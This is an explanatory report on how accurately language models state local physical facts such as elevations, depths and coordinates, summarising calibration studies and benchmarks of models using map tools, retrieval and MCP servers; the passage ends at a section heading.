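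No published test appears to measure calibration on elevations, depths or flood zones. The closest, *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026), tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 201 questions about local events in the Indian state of Maharashtra. Native speakers of Marathi, the state's main language, wrote the questions from local news reports. For example, one question was where in the city of Nashik a tribunal halted tree-felling in 2022.

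Kale asked each model for its confidence before and after it answered. The scores below are expected calibration errors. To calculate one, a tester groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers, and averages the gaps. A model that is always 90% confident but right only 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

| Model and timing | English trivia | The same trivia in Marathi | Local questions in Marathi |
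|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before answering | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, after answering | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after answering | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.255 |

Translating the trivia changed the error fairly little, but the local questions raised it a lot. Presumably the models got more of them wrong without becoming correspondingly less confident. Kale warns that the local questions also differ from the trivia in other ways, so locality may not explain the whole gap. The local questions are also about news, and a model may be better or worse at judging its recall of a physical fact such as a hill's height.

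Confidence barely separated right from wrong answers to the local questions, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.62. GPT-5.4's confidence was also a poor guide to which English trivia questions it should decline, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.61. The drop from trivia to local questions is small enough that, with 201 local questions, it could be due to chance.

On local questions, both models were better calibrated after answering than before. A user may therefore get a more realistic estimate of an answer's accuracy by asking "How likely is that to be right?" after the reply, though the estimate would still be rough, given average calibration gaps of 26 to 29 percentage points.

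Kale also sorted 200 wrong answers by type of mistake. Those with fabricated facts had the highest average confidence, 84% before answering and 76% after. This is partly circular, because the definition of that category includes giving the fabricated fact confidently.

### Do stated error ranges contain the truth?

For a height or a depth, a range is more useful than a confidence percentage. A hiker can plan around "1,850 metres, give or take 50" if the true height usually falls within the range given.

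The evidence on ranges comes from general estimation questions rather than questions about places. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used problems such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, which models answer to the nearest power of ten. They asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for ranges that should contain the true answer 99% of the time, but the ranges contained it only about 65% of the time.

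Requesting a higher confidence level hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the truth 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model draws on only some of the possible answers and leaves out the extremes, whatever confidence level the user requests. When they built the ranges from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to each possible answer, the ranges contained the truth between 85% and 90% of the time. Newer and larger models may give better ranges when asked directly.

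A tester can also correct the ranges with a method called conformal prediction. For example, if a tester asks a model for 95% ranges for the heights of 500 surveyed hills and finds that 95% of the true heights are either inside the range or no more than 120 metres beyond it, widening every future range by 120 metres at each end should include about 95% of the true heights. Epstein and colleagues got almost exactly the intended coverage this way.

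The correction works only on average, and only for questions like those used to calculate it. In the July temperature test, about 6% of the points were above 2,000 metres, where GPT-5's errors were by far the largest. Corrected 95% ranges could miss the true temperature at most of those points and still contain it 95% of the time overall. They would also be needlessly wide for lowland towns.

### A hundred answers about one column

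If a model gives different answers when asked the same question several times, it probably hasn't learned the fact. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence that it has, because every answer comes from the same weights and can repeat the same mistake.

Abbasi and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 times each for the coordinates of St. Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck. They compared the answers with the column's true position and, for each model, drew an ellipse that should contain 95% of its answers.

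| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Average position | 214 m too far north, 39 m too far east | 316 m too far north, 2–3 m too far east |
| Standard deviation, north–south | 153 m | 18.5 m |
| Standard deviation, east–west | 32 m | 15 m |
| Distance from the ellipse's centre to its edge | 376 m along, 72 m across | 45 m along, 37 m across |
| RMSE | 268 m | 317 m |

Gemini's answers were far more consistent, but they were consistently in the wrong place. A position is inside the ellipse if

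(distance north or south / 45)² + (distance east or west / 37)² ≤ 1,

with distances in metres from the average answer. For the true position of the column, this gives (316 / 45)² + (3 / 37)² ≈ 49, so the column is about seven times as far from the centre as the edge of the ellipse. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives (214 / 376)² + (39 / 72)² ≈ 0.6, which is inside. (GPT-4o's ellipse leans about 5 degrees, but correcting for that doesn't change the result.) The less consistent model gave a better idea of how wrong it could be.

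Gemini's ellipse misses the column because it measures only how much the answers differ from each other. The 316-metre bias accounts for more than 99% of Gemini's squared RMSE. Averaging the 100 answers would reduce the scatter to about 2 metres in each direction but leave the bias unchanged. Someone who took that scatter as the margin of error would greatly underestimate the error.

Abbasi and colleagues suggest that famous landmarks shifted the answers north. The Golden Roof, the Court Church and the City Tower are all north of the column and are widely written about. The Golden Roof is roughly 350 metres north, which fits Gemini's answers well. But this explanation comes from looking at a map, not from an experiment. Gemini's longitude was almost exactly right, so it may instead have learned the correct longitude and a wrong latitude. Repeating the test on monuments with famous neighbours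 to the south or west would help show which explanation is right.

Asking a second model wouldn't have exposed the error either. Both models put the column too far north, and the average positions they gave were closer to each other than either was to the column.

### Six decimal places

The prompt in the Innsbruck test required coordinates with six decimals. One unit in the sixth decimal of latitude is about 11 centimetres, so both models' typical errors were more than 2,000 times the precision that six decimals imply.

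Rounded to two decimals, Gemini's average answer and the column's true coordinates are both 47.27° north, 11.39° east. Each rounded figure covers a band about a kilometre wide. That fairly reflects what the model had learned, which would get a visitor to the right part of Innsbruck but not to the column.

No published study appears to have measured how extra digits in a chatbot's answer affect what people do, but they could easily cause harm. Surveyors normally give only the digits they can support, so readers learn to treat a precise figure as a measured one. Suppose a chatbot tells a skipper that the water over a harbour sill is 2.34 metres deep, and the boat needs 2.10 metres. The skipper sees 24 centimetres of clearance, but if the answer could be off by half a metre, the water may be too shallow. An answer of "somewhere between 2 and 3 metres" would probably have led the skipper to check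 a chart.

A model can also give extra digits that nobody requested. If it has learned that a pass is "about 1,500 metres" high and converts the figure to feet, it may answer 4,921, which looks like a survey result. A phone map similarly hides the uncertainty in coordinates by putting a pin on a single building.

Specialised systems have the same gap. *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models* (2025) describes a model that turns written descriptions of locations into coordinates, and lists its lack of an uncertainty measure as a limitation. Without one, a biologist using the coordinates to find a rare plant couldn't tell whether to search one field or a whole valley.

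### Giving a less precise answer

A model that doesn't know enough to answer precisely can give a broader answer instead of refusing. In GPSBench, Gemini-2.5-Pro usually got the city wrong but the country right, so naming only the country would have avoided most of its mistakes.

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained four open models to answer less precisely when they are less confident. They asked each model about the births and deaths of famous people, collected 20 answers to each question, and looked for the most precise detail that at least 16 answers shared. They then trained the model to give that detail, which would be "France" if the answers named different French cities. If the answers had too little in common, they trained it to reply "I don't know".

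Ellinger and Groh scored a wrong answer as −1, a refusal as 0 and a right answer as up to 1, depending on its precision. These are the results for places, with the average score multiplied by 100. The last column is for untrained models prompted to give a less precise answer when unsure of the details, and to decline if they had no reliable answer.

| Model | Original | After training | With an instruction only |
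|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −34 | 10 | −33 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −12 | 5 | −25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −19 | 12 | −17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19 | 17 | 33 |

Training helped the three smaller models. Ministral's share of right answers fell from 44% to 32%, so its score must have risen because it gave far fewer wrong answers. For Gemma, the largest model, the instruction worked better than training. People who use the much larger models behind leading chatbots may get safer answers by asking for the most precise answer the model can support, though one result from one model is weak evidence.

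The training has the same weakness as the repeated questions about the column. Ellinger and Groh point out that the shared detail is whatever the model keeps producing, whether or not it's true. They also didn't test heights or depths, where an equivalent answer would be something such as "between 1,500 and 2,000 metres".

### Evidence about the wrong place

Text retrieval can also make a model overconfident, because a retrieved passage can fully answer the question but for a different town. Ravi and colleagues built a system called GeoRisk-RAG to catch this error and tested it on 449 wildfire questions taken from government advice pages in 19 US states. About half the questions would have a different answer if they were asked about another place.

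The system finds the place names in the question and in each passage and looks them up in Wikidata, a public database. For each place it builds a hierarchy, such as Portland, Multnomah County, Oregon, the Pacific Northwest and the United States. It measures the distance between two places by counting the steps from the question's place up to the nearest level the two hierarchies share, and down to the passage's place. It ranks passages first by that distance and then by how closely their wording matches the question.

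The system answers if its best evidence is about the right place, answers with a warning if that evidence covers a larger area or only part of the place, and declines if it is about somewhere else. For a question about Oregon, it would answer with a warning if its best evidence were a passage about Portland, but decline if the passage were about California.

These results are for the questions that depended on location. False confidence means giving an answer based on evidence that was irrelevant or about the wrong place, without a warning.

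| Method | False confidence | Correct answers | Appropriate warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text retrieval | 9.5% | 67.9% | 0.9% |
| Matching the place name exactly | 2.3% | 61.5% | 0.5% |
| GeoRisk-RAG | 0.9% | 76.1% | 19.5% |

There were about 220 such questions, so the number of falsely confident answers fell from roughly 21 to 2. Matching the place name exactly would alone have cut it to about 5, but with fewer correct answers. The ladder therefore seems to help mainly by letting the system use evidence that a strict match would discard.

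A system can rarely show false confidence and still give wrong answers. GeoRisk-RAG almost never showed false confidence, but almost a quarter of its responses didn't match the reference answer. A retrieved passage can be about the right town but out of date, or the model can misread it. Another language model scored the responses, so some of the labels may also be wrong.

One question was whether anyone had improved early detection of wildfires in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The document collection had nothing on this for Albuquerque. GeoRisk-RAG answered using passages about New Mexico, with a warning that they applied to the whole state, and its answer agreed with the reference. The other methods declined to answer.

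State-level evidence helps when the state runs the service or makes the rule, because the answer is likely to be the same in every town, but it misleads when towns set their own rules, as Ashland and Bend do for planting near houses. An Ashland resident who read only that Oregon has no such rule could break the city's rule by planting a flammable hedge against the house. The warning would be more useful with a note that towns can set stricter rules and advice to check with the city.

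People may also learn to skip warnings if they see too many. GeoRisk-RAG gave warnings on 31.6% of the questions whose answers didn't depend on location, compared with 19.5% of those whose answers did. The scoring counted these warnings as appropriate, but a reader who sees one on general advice about packing an emergency bag may pay less attention to a warning on an answer that does depend on location.

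State-level evidence isn't good enough for most local physical facts, even with a warning attached. New Mexico's land ranges from below 900 metres to above 4,000, so even an accurate passage about the state's elevation is almost no help in estimating the elevation of one street in Albuquerque.

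## How much do maps and databases improve a model's answers?

A map tool can read the elevation of a street in Albuquerque from an ordinary file, so the model doesn't have to recall it. But the tool needs a point as input and returns only a number. The model still has to work out the right point from the user's question and use the number to write a reply.

### From question to reply

Suppose someone asks, "How high is my house on Central Avenue in Albuquerque?"

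The model first has to find the place's coordinates by sending a name or address to a geocoder. Central Avenue crosses the city and climbs roughly 200 metres between the Rio Grande and the foothills, so the elevation at its midpoint could be 100 metres too high or too low for this house. A house number would remove nearly all of that error, and a careful chatbot would ask for one.

The model then chooses an elevation dataset. Some datasets give the height of the ground, while others include roofs and trees. To compare the house with an official flood level, a resident also needs both heights measured from the same zero point, called the vertical datum.

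Next, the model calls the tool with the coordinates, about 35.08 and −106.65. If it drops the minus sign, the point moves to the mountains of north-central China. The ground there is also well over 1,000 metres high, so the result may not look wrong.

The tool might return a height as 1,585 with the unit "m", and a model that overlooked the unit could report 1,585 feet instead of 5,200. A model can misread times in the same way. According to Google's *MCP Reference*, which documents a set of tools for Google Maps data, a model has to request weather by local date and hour but gets the sunset time back in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). A 7:40 p.m. summer sunset in California therefore comes back as 2:40 a.m.

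Finally, the model writes the reply, ideally with the source and the datum, and can still change a correct number. Google's *Maps Experience agent tools*, the product page for the same tools, warns developers that the final response "might not include the exact information" that the tools returned.

### Who does the work?

Developers can divide these steps between the model and ordinary software in several ways.

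Text retrieval needs no spatial data and can cover anything someone has written down, such as a mountain road closure. It won't help much with the house on Central Avenue, because hardly any web pages give the elevation of an ordinary house.

A fixed data service fetches the same kinds of facts for every question before the model starts writing. The wildfire program described earlier, for example, looks up the population, vegetation and weather around each fire. The model can't skip a lookup or choose the wrong dataset. But it gets only the facts that the developers anticipated, and irrelevant ones may make its answers less accurate. In the ENC-QA chart test, a single true but irrelevant fact lowered accuracy to chance.

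Developers can also give the model a set of tools and let it decide which to call and in what order. The model can then combine them in ways nobody planned, for example by finding the area within a 10-minute walk of two addresses and searching it for pharmacies. This uses more tokens, because the model has to read the tool descriptions and every result, and it gives the model more chances to choose badly. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Barrier-free GeoQA Portal*, note that errors rise sharply as a single agent has to call more tools, so their system splits the work among several agents and leaves the calculations to fixed functions. For example, when a user asks about the south of Maxvorstadt, a district of Munich, a geocoder returns a box around the district and the system keeps the southern half.

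The most flexible design lets the model write its own database queries or programs for GIS software. The model could then answer questions that no ready-made tool covers, such as what share of a town's homes stand lower than the top of its levee. However, the code may fail, or run and return a wrong answer. Many databases store positions in degrees, so a query for pubs within 200 metres of a garage could treat the 200 as degrees and return every pub in the database.

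Feng and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4 wrote correct database queries 55% of the time, compared with 93% for people. On the harder questions about OpenStreetMap, its queries were correct only 22% of the time. Models have become much better at writing code since then, so those figures are mostly outdated. But models can still make the same kinds of mistakes, such as using place names that don't match the database or writing programs with faulty logic.

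### The Model Context Protocol

Many map tools now connect to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Each chatbot and each data source needs only its own connection to the protocol, so linking 10 chatbots to 20 sources takes 30 connections. Without a standard, it could take 200 separate adapters, one for each pair.

*LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can query a database through a program called an MCP server. The database's owner sets up the server to handle requests. A client in the chatbot's software requests a list of the server's tools, with each tool's name, description and required inputs, and passes it to the model. When the model writes a call, such as an elevation lookup with a latitude and a longitude, the client sends it to the server and adds the result to the model's input. The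 model can then call another tool or reply. The model needs no extra training to do this, so it can use a map server created after it was trained.

The protocol standardises the messages but doesn't ensure that the tools work well. Much depends on the tools' descriptions, which often include instructions. For example, Google tells models to report that no route was found instead of guessing one, and not to infer a pollen level where the data have none. These rules are sensible, but a model can fail to follow them, as it can with any other instructions in its input.

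### Eighty-two questions about one city

Choudhary and colleagues also measured how much tools help. They wrote 82 questions about West Lafayette, Indiana, using places and roads from a 35.7-square-kilometre extract of OpenStreetMap. Seventy questions name their places directly, ten for each of seven operations, and the other 12 use nicknames and descriptions.

| Operation | Sample question | Full marks for | GPT-6 Luna with tools |
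|---|---|---|---|
| Geocoding | What are the coordinates of a certain gym? | A point within 50 m | 100% |
| Reverse geocoding | What is at 40.423297, −86.901085? | The right place or address | 100% |
| Direction | Which way is a university building from a restaurant? | The right one of eight compass points | 100% |
| Route | How far is it by bike from a school to a church? | A distance within 1% | 100% |
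| Range | Which pharmacies lie inside a certain rectangle? | The exact set | 99.3% |
| Nearest places | Which five supermarkets are nearest to a school? | The exact set | 98.9% |
| Spatial join | Which pairs of car repair shops and pubs are at most 200 m apart? | The exact set of pairs | 97.2% |

Answers that list several places can earn partial credit:

score = 2 × correct places listed / (places listed + places in the reference answer)

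If the rectangle contains four pharmacies and the model lists five places, three of them correct, it scores 2 × 3 / (5 + 4) ≈ 0.67.

The researchers ran every configuration three times. Without tools, GPT-6 Luna averaged 3.1% on the 70 direct questions. Almost all of its score came from the ten questions about compass directions, where it got 20%, which contributes 20 / 7 ≈ 2.9 points to the average. Guessing among eight compass points would score 12.5% on average, so with only ten questions, the 20% could be luck.

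More reasoning hardly improved the score. Raising the effort from low to high brought it to 4.3%, while the average time rose from 6.2 to 28.5 seconds and the cost nearly quadrupled. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best result without tools, at 12.0%.

GPT-6 Luna scored 99.3% with tools from Limo, a 12-tool MCP server that the same researchers built on an OpenStreetMap database. Each tool does one job. The range search, for instance, accepts a place that the model has already resolved, but not a name. So if the geocoder fails, the model gets an error it can correct, rather than a plausible list of pharmacies around the wrong place. The tools also give each place an identifier for later calls, so the model never has to copy out a building's outline.

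Grounding added little time or expense. The average response time rose from 6.18 to 6.36 seconds. The increase was small partly because the map database ran on the researchers' own computer, and a distant server would add to the delay. A thousand questions cost about 42 cents with tools and 19 cents without. Token use rose 7.7-fold, but the cost rose only 2.2-fold because most of the extra tokens were input, which costs less than output.

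### Other models and other tools

| Model | Without tools | With Limo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 99.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 11.5% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.0% | 73.6% |

In a comparison of models from different companies, every model scored between 92.2% and 100.0% with Limo. GPT-OSS 120B, which was tested only in a separate comparison of OpenAI's models, scored well below that range. It averaged 0.57 failed tool calls per question. Failed calls don't always lead to wrong answers, since a MiniMax model averaged 0.60 and still scored 99.7% by recovering from them. But a model that uses tools poorly can lose much of the benefit of a good map.

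The 12 indirect questions needed more interpretation. One asks for the direction of "Purdue's basketball arena" from "B-Dubs", a nickname for the restaurant chain Buffalo Wild Wings. GPT-6 Luna scored 95.8% at low reasoning effort and 100% at high effort, a difference of only one or two answers. Two of its mistakes came from choosing the wrong Starbucks next to a Chipotle. It made about five tool calls per question, compared with 2.7 on the direct ones.

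Two rival MCP servers did much worse than Limo on the direct questions, although all three used the same map extract and the same model, GPT-6 Luna. A server from NERV systems scored 50.8%, and one by the developer a-tsitanov scored 75.8%. The a-tsitanov server has no routing tool. The model could write its own database queries but still scored zero on routes, which accounts for 14 of the 24 points lost. The NERV server has no spatial join tool, and the model scored zero on spatial join questions. Both servers also used more tokens than Limo, as the model tried to work around the missing tools.

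The comparison's design favours Limo, because the same team built Limo and wrote the questions, and Limo has a tool for each of the seven operations. The team also produced the reference distances with GraphHopper, Limo's routing program. The NERV server uses a different program, which could return a reasonable route whose length falls outside the 1% tolerance. The results show that a missing tool can greatly reduce accuracy, but not whether Limo is better designed than a rival with the same coverage.

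### The same map on both sides

Limo's answers and the reference answers both come from OpenStreetMap, so LimoBench measures how faithfully a model uses the map, and the map itself could be wrong. If a pharmacy has closed but is still on the map, the reference answer will include it, and a model that lists it will score higher than one that correctly leaves it out. Surveyors avoid this problem by testing an elevation model against independent checkpoints. The equivalent here would be to check the places in person in West Lafayette.

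Maps and databases improve a model's answers only if the model reports their results faithfully. When it does, most of the remaining error comes from the data, such as the survey errors behind a charted depth.

The questions also cover only places and routes in one small American city, with ten questions for each operation. None is about an elevation, a depth or a flood zone, so the models never had to deal with a vertical datum or an old survey. In a preliminary test without tools, two models generally made larger errors in West Lafayette and Indianapolis than in Chicago and New York, so tools may help less in places where models are already more accurate.

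### What the map companies offer

A developer who doesn't want to run a map database can pay for access to one. Google, Mapbox and Esri (which makes the GIS software ArcGIS) offer MCP servers.

| Fact | Google | Mapbox | Esri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of a named place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distance by road | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weather, air quality and pollen | Yes | No | No |
| Ground elevation | No | No | Yes |
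| Charted depth, tides or flood zones | No | No | No |

Google's server has six tools, and the only one devoted to physical conditions covers weather, air quality and pollen. It provides temperature, wind, rain, humidity and air pressure for up to ten days ahead, but only for the past 24 hours. A chatbot could use it to look up tomorrow's temperature in Innsbruck but not the average July temperature there.

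Mapbox has more tools, many of which do geometry. One calculates the area of a polygon, a task on which nine of the 14 models in GPSBench scored zero. Mapbox can also prompt the user to choose when a place name has several matches. In chat programs that don't support this, the tool returns its best match, and the user may never learn that there were others.

Esri released a test version of its server to developers on June 29, 2026. Of the three, it comes closest to covering local physical facts because it includes an elevation tool. Questions about depths, tides or flood zones still require a specialised source, such as the water-level data that OceanAI uses.

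Map data can cost far more than the model. Google charges $7 per 1,000 basic requests after the first 10,000 each month, or 0.7 cents each. That is about 17 times what GPT-6 Luna cost per question with Limo, which used free map data, though most people would still find 0.7 cents cheap for a correct answer.

Gemini models can also use a built-in service called Grounding with Google Maps, a text search of Google's data on places, reviews and opening hours. Developers have to switch it on. Google forbids its use for "high risk activities including emergency response services" and warns that results may differ from actual conditions. A chatbot with this service might reliably find a beach café but be no better at predicting when the tide will cut off the beach.

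### A climate report for one field

ClimSight, an open-source system from Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute, combines several of these designs to answer questions about the climate at a particular point. Kuznetsov, Jost and colleagues demonstrate it in *Transforming climate services with LLMs and multi-source data integration* with a question about growing wheat near Marrakech.

The user enters the question and the coordinates. Software finds the address, checks that the point is on land, and fetches its elevation, soil type, land use and record of past disasters. Other parts of the system search climate reports and read temperature, rainfall and wind from climate simulations. One simulation covers 2020 to 2049 in 9-kilometre cells, and another runs to 2100 in 100-kilometre cells. An agent then searches a crop database for the conditions wheat needs, and a language model writes the report.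 With GPT-4o, the whole process took 41 seconds and cost about 8 cents.

The Marrakech report has real numbers, but GPT-4o didn't use them very well. The report describes average August temperatures of 35.1 °C in the 2020s and 36.8 °C in the 2040s as "approach[ing]" wheat's maximum of 27 °C, but they are 8 to 10 degrees above it. August temperatures also hardly matter for wheat in Morocco, because farmers there sow it in autumn and harvest it by early summer.

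The rainfall figures also look wrong. In a second report from the same data, the wettest month of the 2020s has 8.4 millimetres of rain, so a whole year could bring at most 12 × 8.4 ≈ 101 millimetres, roughly half of what Marrakech normally gets. The simulation may be too dry, or the software may have processed its output wrongly, but a farmer who reads the report can't tell which.

Kuznetsov and colleagues tested the system more broadly with 30 questions about places around the world. A language model compared each response with a reference answer and scored it out of 5 on each of several criteria.

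| Set-up | Accuracy | Clarity and coherence | Mean of all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with ClimSight | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o with ClimSight but not its crop and literature agent | 3.3 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o with ClimSight | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| o1-mini with ClimSight | 4.0 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

The older GPT-3.5 Turbo with ClimSight's data did about as well as GPT-4o without it. GPT-4o's answers were almost as clear without the data, but they were less specific, with ranges such as 1 to 5 °C of warming. Clear writing is therefore not a reliable sign that an answer is based on data.

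The scores probably exaggerate the benefit. OpenAI's o1 wrote the reference answers using ClimSight, and the researchers checked them. Any response based on ClimSight's data will tend to resemble those answers, much as Limo's answers match a reference drawn from the same map. The test also didn't check individual temperatures or rainfall totals, so it might have missed the problems in the wheat report.

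A later version can calculate more than 200 standard climate measures, such as the length of droughts, instead of leaving the model to interpret raw data. *Augmenting Large Language Models with Climate Indicator Computation for Next-Generation Climate Services* (Grassi, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) compared four set-ups. The answers were judged by a language model and by human experts who didn't know which system had written each one. The systems with data did better than a plain model, and the calculated measures helped most in making answers useful for decisions and in reporting uncertainty. Giving the model more background information didn't necessarily make its answers more credible.

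Kuznetsov and colleagues, who studied July temperatures, conclude that climate applications need authoritative data where mistakes have serious consequences. That seems right, especially for high ground, where the temperatures GPT-5 recalled were far too high. But coarse data can still mislead a hiker. The air on a ridge 1,000 metres above the average height of a 9-kilometre cell is typically about 6.5 °C colder than the cell's value.

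### Would a web search do as well?

No published study appears to compare web search with direct data queries on the same set of local physical questions. According to The Decoder's *Google brings live Google Maps data to its Gemini models*, Google found in internal tests that Gemini gave much better answers with both Google Maps and web search than with either alone. For a question about live music on Beale Street in Memphis, for example, Maps supplies the opening hours and web search the concert times. This evidence is only loosely relevant, because Google's Maps service is itself a text search and concert times are very different from physical facts such as elevations. The OceanAI test, in which three chatbots failed all seven questions that needed NOAA's data, is more relevant but very small.

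A better test would give one model the same few hundred questions with web search only, with data tools only, and with both. The questions should include tide times and the elevations of ordinary houses. Web search would probably do almost as well as the data tools on tide times, because tide tables are already online as text, but much worse on house elevations.

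## What goes wrong when a model has map tools?

The best models answered almost every LimoBench question about West Lafayette, but most of those questions took only a few tool calls. Professional map work often takes a dozen steps and uses messier data. *GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 349 such tasks from GIS Stack Exchange, a forum where people who use map software ask each other for help.

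### Twelve steps instead of three

The researchers moved each problem to public data from five parts of the United States or from the Netherlands, so that a model couldn't just repeat an answer from the forum. One task, for example, asks for all the ground in Colorado's Front Range with a slope of at least 20%. The models had 128 tools for jobs such as measuring slope, trimming one map layer to the outline of another, and averaging a grid inside a boundary. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote the reference solutions, and three GIS experts checked them step by step. The solutions use 11.7 tool calls on average and 43 at most.

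| Model | Tasks solved | Closeness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 32.7% | 0.66 |
| Claude-4.6-Opus | 29.5% | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.8% | 0.44 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.3% | 0.38 |

Closeness gives partial credit for output that resembles the reference. The runs date from July 2026, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. These newer models would probably score higher, since Claude Fable 5 could write the solutions. However, it could also write its own Python programs, and experts checked its work.

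GPT-OSS-120B scored 73.6% with Limo's map tools but only 12.3% here. Longer chains of steps explain part of the drop. If a model has a 91% chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, it will finish about 75% of three-step tasks (0.91³) but only about 33% of tasks with 11.7 steps (0.91^11.7). Gemini scored about 33%. Real errors aren't independent, because one bad plan can spoil several steps.

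The scoring is also very strict. A number has to be within 0.01% of the reference, which is 15 centimetres for a mountain pass at 1,500 metres. One task asked for a point anywhere inside each neighbourhood around San Francisco Bay. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose points inside the right neighbourhoods, but it did so before converting the map from degrees to metres, so its points differed from the reference and it scored zero. Most people asking for such points would have been happy with the answer. The success rates therefore understate how often the output would be usable.

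Most failures produced no error message. Only 2.9% of Gemini's tool calls returned an error, yet it failed two-thirds of the tasks. Pothuri and colleagues sorted 1,381 failed runs by cause, allowing more than one cause per run. The model left out a necessary step in 28.3% of them, put steps in the wrong order in 18.4%, and used an unsuitable tool in 13.4%. It made a mistake in a formula or setting in only 7.8%. Tasks that every model failed in the same way accounted for 13.8% of the runs, and those tasks may have been unclear.

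The order of steps can change a physical answer. The most common ordering mistake was to change a grid's cell size after calculating slope instead of before. Suppose the ground rises 10 metres and then falls 10 metres within every 20-metre cell. Every slope is 45 degrees, so averaging the slopes over each cell gives 45 degrees. But if a program averages the heights first, all the cells have the same height and the calculated slope is zero.

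The experts had also labelled each task in advance with the traps it contained. Across the six models, the success rate was 15% on tasks with faulty shapes, such as overlapping land parcels, and 28% on tasks without them. It was 22% on tasks with mismatched coordinate systems, and again 28% on tasks without them. Tasks with mixed units or missing data were no harder than average. But models also failed where the experts had marked no trap. All six failed a task that asked them to turn a Dutch land-cover grid into outlines in the national coordinate system. Claude-4.6-Opus made a single tool call and left the outlines in degrees.

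### The wrong place or the wrong data

A model can also go wrong before it calls a tool, by misjudging which data the question needs. *GeoFitBench-LLM* (Vahdat, Badard and Lamontagne, 2026) gave seven models 48 requests and asked only for a list of the necessary datasets and their properties. One request concerned schools in the Montreal neighbourhoods that have a hospital within 300 metres of a main road. Answering it requires data on hospitals, roads, neighbourhood boundaries and schools, and careful calculation can't make up for a missing dataset.

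GPT-5.4 Thinking listed every necessary dataset for 32 of the 48 requests, or 66.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 24, and Gemma 3n, a small open model, for 11. The models' weakest areas included place names and boundaries, words such as "recent", and matching data to the right period. They were more reliable with units and thresholds. The benchmark has only three requests for each kind of difficulty, so the ranking of weaknesses is rough.

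Shared place names can cause large physical errors. The tide at Newport in South Wales can rise and fall by more than 10 metres, while at Newport, Rhode Island, the range is about 1 metre. If a geocoder picks the American city, a tide tool will return an accurate table for Rhode Island that is useless to someone walking on the Welsh mudflats. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should hold back, fails an agent that silently picks one of several candidates and passes one that lists them and asks the user to choose.

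Even when a model looks up the right place, the dataset can be unsuitable. Suppose an official flood level is 12 metres, the ground at a house is at 11 metres and its roof is at 17 metres. An elevation dataset that includes buildings may return 17 metres, so the house appears to be 5 metres above the flood when it would stand in a metre of water. An outdated dataset can also mislead. If builders raised the site by 2 metres after the survey, the old data will show a flood risk that no longer exists. If a quarry has since lowered the ground, the data will miss a new risk.

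### One depth, two zeros

Mixing vertical datums is harder to notice, because both numbers can be correct and in metres. Suppose mean sea level at a port is 1.5 metres above the chart's zero. The seabed at a mooring is 1.8 metres below the chart's zero, and the sea surface is currently 1.1 metres above it. The water is therefore 1.8 + 1.1 = 2.9 metres deep.

An agent might get the depth from the chart, 1.8 metres, and the water level from a gauge that measures from mean sea level. The gauge reads 1.1 − 1.5 = −0.4 metres. If the agent simply adds the two numbers, it reports

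1.8 + (−0.4) = 1.4 metres,

which is half the true depth. Now suppose it gets the depth from a scientific seabed grid, which gives 3.3 metres below mean sea level, and the tide from an official table, which gives 1.1 metres above the chart's zero. Adding those gives

3.3 + 1.1 = 4.4 metres.

The correct calculation includes the difference between the zeros:

water depth = depth + water level + (zero of the water level − zero of the depth).

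When heights are measured from the chart's zero, the chart and the gauge give 1.8 − 0.4 + (1.5 − 0) = 2.9 metres. The seabed grid and the tide table give the same result, 3.3 + 1.1 + (0 − 1.5) = 2.9 metres.

The answer of 1.4 metres might send a yacht that needs 2 metres to another mooring unnecessarily. The answer of 4.4 metres could put a boat that needs 3.5 metres aground. Taking more readings wouldn't help, because they would all be off by the same 1.5 metres. The software wouldn't flag either wrong answer, because both are ordinary depths for a mooring.

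To avoid the mistake, the agent needs to know which datum each number uses and how far apart the two datums are at that port. The difference varies along a coast, so using a figure from another harbour could replace a large error with a smaller one that is even harder to spot. If a tool returns "3.3" with no datum, the agent can't make the correction and shouldn't do the calculation. None of the traps that Pothuri and colleagues labelled is specifically about vertical datums, so their results don't show how often agents make this mistake.

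Unit errors can also remain after several rounds of checking. In *GIScience in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a map-drawing agent had ten rounds to review and improve its map of hospitals in Pennsylvania, but the scale bar on the final map was labelled "Mm" (megametres) instead of "km". GPT-4o had detected the problem and set the unit to kilometres, so the fault may have been in the drawing software.

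### Coarse cells and empty results

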